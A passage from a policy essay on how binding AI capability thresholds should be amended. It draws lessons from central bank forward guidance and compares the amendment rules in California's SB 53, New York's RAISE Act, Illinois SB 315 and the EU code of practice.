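Even in accounting, the fear of being challenged may be partly mistaken. *Are Juries More Likely to Second-Guess Auditors under Imprecise Accounting Standards?* found in an experiment that a vague standard made jurors more likely to second-guess auditors when the client's reporting was cautious, but less likely when it was aggressive. If jurors treated AI developers the same way, vague wording would protect the ones who took the most risk. Company lawyers would presumably learn this, and the fear of being challenged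 would then restrain developers less.

Khrakovsky (2025) found that issuing recent American accounting standards on leases and revenue led companies to disclose more errors and update more of their old policies in those areas, even before the standards took effect. Revising a standard can therefore uncover mistakes unrelated to the new wording, a benefit that the earlier estimates of amendment cost left out.

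### Two central banks choose a number

By 2012, the US Federal Reserve had cut its main interest rate almost to zero and wanted people to expect it to stay there, since companies invest more readily if they think cheap credit will last. It had been giving a date, mid-2015, but in December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced this with a threshold. It said it expected to keep the rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, provided that projected inflation was no higher than 2.5% and long-term inflation expectations stayed stable.

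According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*, a few officials preferred a description in words to numerical thresholds, partly because the public might mistake the thresholds for the Fed's long-run goals. A few also warned that people might expect an immediate rate rise once unemployment reached 6.5%.

The Bank of England followed in August 2013 with an unemployment threshold of 7%. Its *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains that the rate-setting committee rejected vague guidance because people could misread a phrase such as "an extended period". The committee also rejected a date because people could not infer from it how the Bank would respond to surprises.

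The committee's underlying concern was slack, the economy's unused capacity. Nobody can observe slack directly, and estimates were especially uncertain because nobody knew why British productivity had been so weak. The committee chose unemployment as a proxy because the figures are fairly stable, statisticians seldom revise them much, and the public understands them.

The committee then limited the proxy's role by calling 7% a "threshold" and not a "trigger", meaning that it would reconsider the interest rate at that point but would not have to raise it. It also listed three "knockouts" that would cancel the promise early. The committee would judge two of them, on forecast inflation and on inflation expectations. A separate committee at the Bank would judge the third, a threat to financial stability, and make its judgment public.

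Both banks badly misjudged how soon unemployment would fall. Projections from the Federal Reserve (2012) implied that the US rate would reach 6.5% during 2015. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) gave even odds that British unemployment would reach 7% by the third quarter of 2016.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2012 | August 2013 |
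| Latest unemployment rate at the time | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| Expected to reach it | During 2015 | As likely after late 2016 as before |
| What happened | 6.7% by March 2014 | 6.9% in the three months to February 2014 |
| New guidance | March 2014 | February 2014 |

In Britain, the forecast failed because of weak productivity, which the committee had said it did not understand. Productivity stayed weak, so companies met rising demand by hiring. Almost half a million more people found work in the six months after the announcement, according to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014). The Bank also lowered its estimate of the unemployment rate the economy could sustain, so unemployment of 7% left more slack in the economy than it had thought.

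The mistake didn't force either bank into a bad decision. In December 2013, the Federal Reserve said it would probably keep rates near zero "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5%. In March 2014, it dropped that threshold and said it would consider "a wide range of information" (Federal Reserve 2014). The Bank of England said in February 2014 that it would aim to use up the remaining slack over two to three years, and it kept its rate at 0.5% after unemployment fell below its threshold.

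Both banks moved in the opposite order from the one the real-options argument recommends, although supporters of waiting could point out that both ended up with vaguer guidance. The banks used a number while they were far from their goal and turned to judgment as they got closer. Janet Yellen, then chair of the Fed, explained why in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014). While unemployment was above 6.5%, officials could be sure the economy was well short of full employment, so one crude indicator was enough. As the economy got closer to full employment, they needed to look at many indicators.

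Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted against the change and wanted a new number instead. The Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014) sets out his proposal that the Fed lower the threshold to 5.5%, keep a limit on forecast inflation, and add an explicit escape clause for risks to financial stability. He thought the old threshold had been highly effective, and that the vaguer text weakened the Fed's credibility on inflation and created uncertainty that would hold back the economy. His proposal was in effect an amendable commitment, and the 6.5% episode does not show that it would have failed.

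### What people made of the thresholds

The Bank of England used surveys to find out whether its promise had changed expectations. The table gives the share of respondents in each.

| | Companies (Markit survey, 231) | Companies (Bank's own survey, 1,574) | Households (973) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected low rates to last longer because of the guidance | 45% | 47% | 23% |
| Expected rates to rise sooner | 14% | 19% | 13% |
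| More confident about the economy or their own finances | 58% | 74% | 15% |
| Less confident | 3% | 1% | 16% |

Companies seem to have understood the promise and found it useful, but only about a fifth of households could pick it out from a list. The surveys were voluntary for companies, and Markit asked about the Bank's recent policies in general, so some of the confidence may have had other causes.

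Economists also understood that 7% was not a trigger. In a Reuters poll in January 2014, they expected unemployment to reach the threshold about 18 months earlier than they had previously forecast, but expected the first rate rise only six months earlier.

There is less evidence on whether replacing the numbers damaged trust. The Bank of England's surveys all took place before it announced the new guidance. Markets hardly reacted when the old guidance lapsed, according to the Bank's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014). In the US, the Washington Examiner's *Federal Reserve continues the taper, abandons unemployment rate threshold* reported that market expectations were already in line with officials' projections before the Fed dropped its unemployment threshold.

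Johnstone (2014), in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance*, reported that analysts found the new British guidance confusing. Markit (2014), in *Bank of England sets out expected course for interest rates*, counted some 18 economic variables where there had been one, and noted that this gave the Bank a lot of flexibility. On this evidence, a respected institution can drop a precise threshold early without a crisis of confidence, but outsiders then find it harder to predict what it will do.

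### How far the comparison with AI goes

A biology test score, like the unemployment rate, is much easier to measure than the thing that matters. Yellen's reasoning also applies to the quick biology tests, which are most informative when the score is low, so it supports setting a precise score for them now.

The banks' thresholds are a poor guide to what should happen above that score. The banks promised to leave interest rates alone until unemployment fell far enough, after which they were free to decide again, whereas a capability threshold is supposed to remove some of the developer's discretion once a model crosses it. OpenAI's indicative scores already work like the Bank's threshold. If an AI company copied that design for its binding thresholds, it would regain its discretion just when it had the most to gain from a lenient decision. A cannot-rule-out rule avoids this because the safeguards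 come first.

AI companies could more easily adopt the way the banks changed their guidance. Both banks announced the new version while the old number still applied, gave reasons, and published how each member voted. Kocherlakota's objection appeared in the same statement as the decision. When an AI company rewrites a threshold, outsiders rarely learn who inside disagreed.

The central banks also couldn't influence the measurement in the way an AI developer can. Government statisticians produced the unemployment figures, so the Fed couldn't stop counting early, whereas AI developers mostly produce their own figures. In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official budget forecaster, compared its own forecast with the Bank of England's threshold and knockouts in *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013).

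Both banks kept their 2% inflation goal after they dropped their thresholds, and in Britain the government had set that goal. The public could judge the new guidance against it. A developer that replaces its threshold with a standard of "acceptable" risk has no such outside goal.

A central bank that keeps interest rates too low for a few months can raise them at a later meeting. Some of the damage may last, but the bank will see inflation rising and has time to respond. A developer that releases a dangerous model by mistake may get no such warning, and if it has published the model's weights, it can't take them back.

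## Rules for amending a binding threshold

How well an amendable commitment works depends on who can amend it and how easily. The four legal texts that now address this all let a developer change its own thresholds without anyone's permission. They are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

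### What the four texts require

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" defining and assessing its thresholds. A numerical threshold would satisfy this requirement, but a few paragraphs about expert judgment might too. A legislative analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and the act does not direct the state to check whether a threshold is sensible.

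California's SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois copied this rule almost exactly, and none of the three acts defines "material".

New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires slightly more precision. Under the Assembly's text, developers must describe "in detail" how they handle their thresholds. The act also lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules.

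The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual audit from 2028. An independent firm must check whether the developer has met the act's transparency requirements, which include following its own framework. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent.

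Only the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires real precision. For the main risks it names, signatories must define "measurable" tiers based on what a model can do, and leave a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Still, the code allows risk estimates such as "moderate" or "critical", so a company could argue that a measurable tier doesn't need a number.

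| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How precise a threshold must be | No set level; the developer describes its approach | No set level, but a description "in detail" | Same as California | Measurable tiers for the main risks, including one the model hasn't reached |
| Review | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate |
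| Who may change it | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Notice and reasons | New text and justification within 30 days of a material change | Same | Same | A changelog with reasons for every update; the EU's AI Office gets the full text within five business days of its confirmation |
| Outside approval | None | None | None, but a yearly audit of compliance | None |
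| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | None in the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for the framework | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

The code is voluntary. Companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission's powers, which include recalling models, come from the act itself.

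For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, an EU penalty of 3% would be $300 million, a hundred times the most that New York or Illinois could impose for one repeat violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York first set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to a tenth of those amounts.

The public may see less in the EU, however. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, but a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only "as necessary". In the three states, anyone can read all of the framework except the redacted parts.

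METR (2025) wrote a template framework based on the code. Its section on updating has headings for what triggers an assessment, what the assessment contains, and the changelog, but none for approval, because the code doesn't require it.

### One loosening under SB 53

Suppose a developer has put the 10-point biology threshold from the first section in its SB 53 framework. On March 1, 2027, trial results show that novices with its new model score 12 points higher than novices without it. The developer's scientists recheck the answers and find that the graders gave credit for plans that would fail in a laboratory. They conclude that the threshold for this test should be 15 points instead of 10. The developer's leaders adopt the new figure on March 10 and release the model without the safeguards on March 12.

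By the day of release, the developer must publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The 12 points should appear there, unless the developer can justify redacting them to protect something like public safety or a trade secret. The developer must describe any redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years.

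But the developer has until April 9 to publish the new threshold and its justification. For four weeks, anyone who compared the release report with the framework on the company's website would see what looked like a clear breach.

It is unclear whether releasing the model before publishing the new figure would be a violation. The state could argue that a developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and that the published figure was still 10 on March 12. The developer could reply that allowing 30 days to publish a change makes sense only if the change can take effect before it is published. The developer's reading fits the 30-day rule better, but the legislature told courts to interpret the act liberally in light of its purposes, which helps the state. A cautious company would publish the new figure before releasing the model.

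The state could also examine how the developer made the change. SB 53 requires the developer to describe in its framework how it revisits and updates that framework, and to comply with the description. If the developer had promised to apply a new figure only to models tested after the board approved the figure, the March release would break that promise even if 15 was the right number. A developer can therefore use SB 53 to make its own amendment procedure legally binding, although the act doesn't require the procedure to be demanding.

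Finally, the state could challenge the justification under the act's ban on misleading statements. If internal messages showed that managers chose 15 to save the launch date and asked for the regrading afterwards, the Attorney General would have a case. The people who ran the trial would know what had happened, and the act's whistleblower protections could cover them if they reported it.

The Attorney General couldn't use SB 53 to challenge the number itself. An honest justification probably satisfies the act even if most biologists would find it weak.

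In Illinois, an auditor would see the same documents and have to describe any material departure from the requirements and the reason for it, possibly many months after the release.

In the EU, the AI Office would receive the new framework by March 17. Before the release, the developer would also have to write a report justifying in detail why the risk was acceptable and describing foreseeable conditions in which it would no longer be. The code requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. If this rule applies to updates, the model would have to wait until March 24. However, the rule appears in the part about creating a framework, so a company could argue that it covers only the original version.

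### The same release under a vague standard

Suppose a competitor's framework states only that the company will release a model if the risk is "acceptably low". Its trial also comes back at 12 points, and its scientists have the same doubts about the grading. They write a memo concluding that the risk is acceptable, and the company releases the model on March 12.

This company must also summarize its assessment and results by the day of release. But because it has changed no text, it does not have to provide a justification by April 9 or at any other time. It has loosened its threshold as much as the first developer did, without the burden of a formal amendment.

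The state could argue that the company changed its framework in substance, especially if it had treated a 10-point gain as unacceptable the year before. But SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", which excludes unwritten habits. The Attorney General could then sue only if the company misrepresented the trial or skipped a review that its framework described.

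OpenAI handled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex similarly, by interpreting its framework's existing text and promising to clarify it later. The notice rule in the three states doesn't cover this kind of change, which gives companies another reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks.

A modest addition to the rules would narrow the gap by requiring every developer to disclose, with each release, how it interpreted its threshold and whether the same evidence would have led to a different decision at its previous release. Companies with vague standards would then also have to explain their changes of mind.

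### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53.

Anthropic says it keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy separate because the policy sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, whatever the law requires. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic adds that it wants to concentrate on its most important measures without addressing every legal obligation. The two documents also define "catastrophic risk" differently. In the voluntary policy, it means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. The legal definition starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries.

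The objection is that a company with two documents can put the promises it is likely to keep in the one the state can enforce, and its more ambitious promises in the other. Nobody at the company has to plan this, because the lawyers who review the binding document will push to keep ambitious promises out of it.

Anthropic's descriptions of the two documents only partly support the objection. The compliance framework covers hacking, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons in February 2026, so the binding framework is broader in that respect. It also has tiers for judging what models can do.

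The binding compliance framework covers more kinds of weapon than the voluntary policy, but some of Anthropic's more exacting promises appear to be outside it. Anthropic's summary of the framework doesn't mention automated research, for which the voluntary policy has its most precise threshold. The plan to have outside experts review Anthropic's risk reports is also in the voluntary policy. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments".

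The split has a reasonable defense. If Anthropic had to put everything in one enforceable document, each missed goal might lead to a lawsuit, so it would probably delete the ambitious goals. Outsiders would then lose public targets they can criticize the company for missing. The split mainly reduces legal exposure. It does little to reduce paperwork, since Anthropic publishes a changelog for its voluntary policy anyway.

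A changelog can also fail to highlight important changes. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found that the company's version history page didn't highlight the changes to its early promise about ASL-4, although a marked-up document linked from the page discussed them. If Anthropic left a similar gap in a justification that SB 53 required, the Attorney General could question whether it had justified the change.

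A court might not accept the split. The voluntary policy is a documented set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which is how SB 53 defines a framework. Anthropic's narrower definition of catastrophe doesn't obviously help it, because anything that threatened human existence would also exceed the 50 deaths in SB 53's definition. Anthropic could reply that the act requires a company to publish one framework covering ten listed subjects, and that it has done so. If the state won, it could enforce more of companies' existing promises, but companies would probably make fewer in future.

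### A delay before loosening takes effect

None of the four texts has separate procedures for loosening and tightening a threshold. The closest provision is the EU requirement that a framework remain at least "state-of-the-art", which might prevent a company from falling behind its peers. Stronger rules could treat loosening and tightening differently, since the errors they risk are so unequal.

One option is for a loosened threshold to take effect 90 days after publication and a tightened one to take effect immediately. In the March example, the developer would have had to put safeguards on the model or postpone the release.

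A delay makes amending a threshold more burdensome, because a developer whose correction is right has to keep needless safeguards for longer. It also makes an unjustified loosening less likely, since the developer's motive to loosen is strongest when a release is days away, and a delayed change would come too late for that release. Critics would have three months to find mistakes in the developer's reasons for the change.

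The 40-or-80 example gives a rough idea of how strict the amendment rules should be. Blocking a justified loosening loses 8 on average for each model released in the meantime, while blocking an unjustified one saves 88. With those numbers, a delay is worthwhile if more than about one loosening in twelve is unjustified.

A company could get around the waiting period by publishing a looser threshold months before it needed one, when nobody had a particular model to worry about. It could also keep several in reserve. A proposed change should therefore lapse if the company doesn't adopt it soon after the waiting period ends. The waiting period also achieves little if no one can block the change, because a bad threshold still takes effect after 90 days. And it could do harm in an emergency, for example if defenders needed a restricted model to repair software during a large cyberattack. A narrow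 exception for named users would be safer than suspending the waiting period for everyone.

### Free tightening and reviewed loosening

A stricter rule would let developers tighten a threshold whenever they liked, but would require an independent reviewer to approve any loosening. The review would add a fee and several weeks of work. It should also reduce unjustified loosening more than a delay would, because the reviewer could refuse.

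Illinois already has most of what it would need to review a proposed loosening of a threshold. Its auditors must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and they can see unredacted evidence. But they only check compliance after the fact. A legislature could also have them judge whether the developer's evidence supports a loosening before it takes effect. That question is narrower than the ones METR addressed in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so answering it should take less time.

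Anthropic supports something similar for the whole industry. It thinks the best way to implement its recommendations is for third parties to decide which developers must make an argument for safety and whether that argument is adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this under voluntary agreements until governments set up a system.

Reviewers may be too lenient if the developer chooses and pays them. Illinois prohibits a fee that depends on the result, but a firm that wants next year's contract will still be reluctant to upset its client. It would be better for a regulator to assign the reviewer and collect the fee.

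The rule could also discourage tightening, because a developer that can lower a threshold on its own but needs permission to raise it again has a reason not to lower it. One remedy is to let the developer tighten provisionally, for perhaps six months, and return to the old threshold without review if it announced at the start that it might.

It can also be hard to decide whether a change is a loosening. When Anthropic reworded its research threshold in July 2026, it both cleared up an ambiguity and narrowed the threshold. A developer could also keep the threshold but replace the test with an easier one. The reviewer could deal with both problems by applying the old and new rules, including their tests, to the developer's recent models and those it is still training. If any model would need fewer safeguards under the new rules, the change is a loosening.

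### Expiry dates

A threshold could also expire on a stated date unless the developer renewed it. The yearly reviews in the state laws are a weak form of this, because a company can review an outdated threshold and leave it unchanged.

A threshold is easier to amend if it has an expiry date. When everyone expects a new figure in January, changing it is less controversial, and staff can plan the necessary studies. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU safety chapter wanted similar predictability for the code itself. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommend regular reviews, such as every two years, with immediate updates only in rare emergencies.

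The chairs also gave an example of a threshold that was already becoming outdated, the AI Act's presumption that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update it or consider measures other than computing power.

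Expiry could make unjustified loosening more or less common. It forces the company to defend a lenient threshold that it might otherwise keep for years. But weakening a threshold at a routine renewal will attract less attention than weakening it between renewals. Loosening a threshold at renewal should therefore require the same evidence and review as loosening it at any other time.

The worst outcome is that a threshold expires and nothing replaces it. Anthropic dropped its own deadline for defining the ASL-4 tests, so a developer could plausibly miss a renewal date too. If expiry left the developer free to release models as it pleased, it would benefit from doing nothing. It might also argue that it owed no justification under SB 53, because it hadn't modified the text, which already contained the expiry date.

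A stricter default should take over when a threshold expires, which would give the developer a good reason to renew on time. For example, the developer might have to put full safeguards on any model more capable than the last one it had cleared. A short extension would be sensible if an important trial was about to finish.

### A default for doubtful cases

A cannot-rule-out rule makes many amendments unnecessary, because when the evidence gets less clear, the developer applies the safeguards under the existing text. The rule also prevents the developer from treating a lack of evidence as permission to skip them.

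Another advantage of a cannot-rule-out rule is that it encourages the research that the real-options argument for waiting depends on. If a developer must add safeguards only after someone proves that a model is dangerous, the developer benefits from small trials, which seldom prove anything. Under a cannot-rule-out rule, a small trial leaves a wide range of possible effects, so the safeguards stay on. A company that wants to remove them therefore has a reason to pay for a larger trial.

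The EU code has parts of such a rule. It requires a safety margin, and under one of its recitals companies will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with simpler ones. But each company proposes its own "appropriate" margin, and a small enough margin would make the margin requirement nearly meaningless.

The developer also needs to define "rule out" in advance. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI acted on doubt about hacking but not on doubt about autonomy. A good rule would cover every condition in the threshold, including those that nobody can measure yet. Where there is a trial, the rule could apply to the whole 95% interval, as in the biology example. Outsiders would still have to check the elicitation, because weak elicitation can lower the whole interval.

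The rule will fail if its consequences are too severe, as Anthropic's experience with its pause commitment suggests. Doubt should trigger safeguards that the company can sustain, while a pause should require stronger evidence of danger.

### Escape clauses tied to competitors

An escape clause lets a developer depart from a threshold without rewriting it, which makes departing very easy. In California, a developer that used a clause already in its framework would be following the framework, so it would not have to give a new justification unless the clause required one. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement.

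The best argument for such a clause is that a temporary exception may keep the company from abandoning the threshold. Anthropic gave up that commitment altogether partly because it feared falling behind less careful competitors.

But these clauses also make unjustified loosening more likely. The developer has to judge a competitor's model and safeguards, which it knows much less about than its own, and it benefits from concluding that the competitor is careless. Even honest judgments could cause a chain reaction. Suppose three companies each promise to stay slightly more protective than the least careful company in the market. If that company drops its safeguards, the three can reduce theirs almost to nothing without breaking their promises.

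Anthropic's policy now treats competitors in the opposite way. It commits the company to follow the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This can't start a race to lower standards, but each company may wait for the others to move first, and Anthropic itself decides whether it is confident.

An outside body could make either kind of clause more trustworthy by deciding whether its condition holds. The EU's AI Office is well placed to do this for companies that sign the code, because it receives their unredacted frameworks. It could confirm that a competitor lacked comparable safeguards without revealing the details. This check would work badly for competitors that hadn't signed the code, because the AI Office might know little more about them than the developer does. Any exception should also end on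 a fixed date, so that the developer has to prove its case again.

### Who could introduce these rules

A developer could already write any of these procedures into its SB 53 framework, and California could then enforce them. But each added step would give the developer another way to violate its framework, while a competitor with only a short paragraph on updating would avoid that risk. Companies are therefore unlikely to adopt the stricter procedures unless the law requires their competitors to do the same.

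When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology changes. Of the three states, New York has gone furthest in allowing this. Its new office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". These could plausibly include advance notice before a developer loosens a threshold, or a comparison of the old and new thresholds on recent models. The wording less clearly gives the office power to make developers get outside approval.

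In California, amending a binding threshold would take a new law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers. It must consider, among other factors, whether people other than the developer can verify that a definition applies. SB 53 sets no such test for the thresholds that developers write for themselves.
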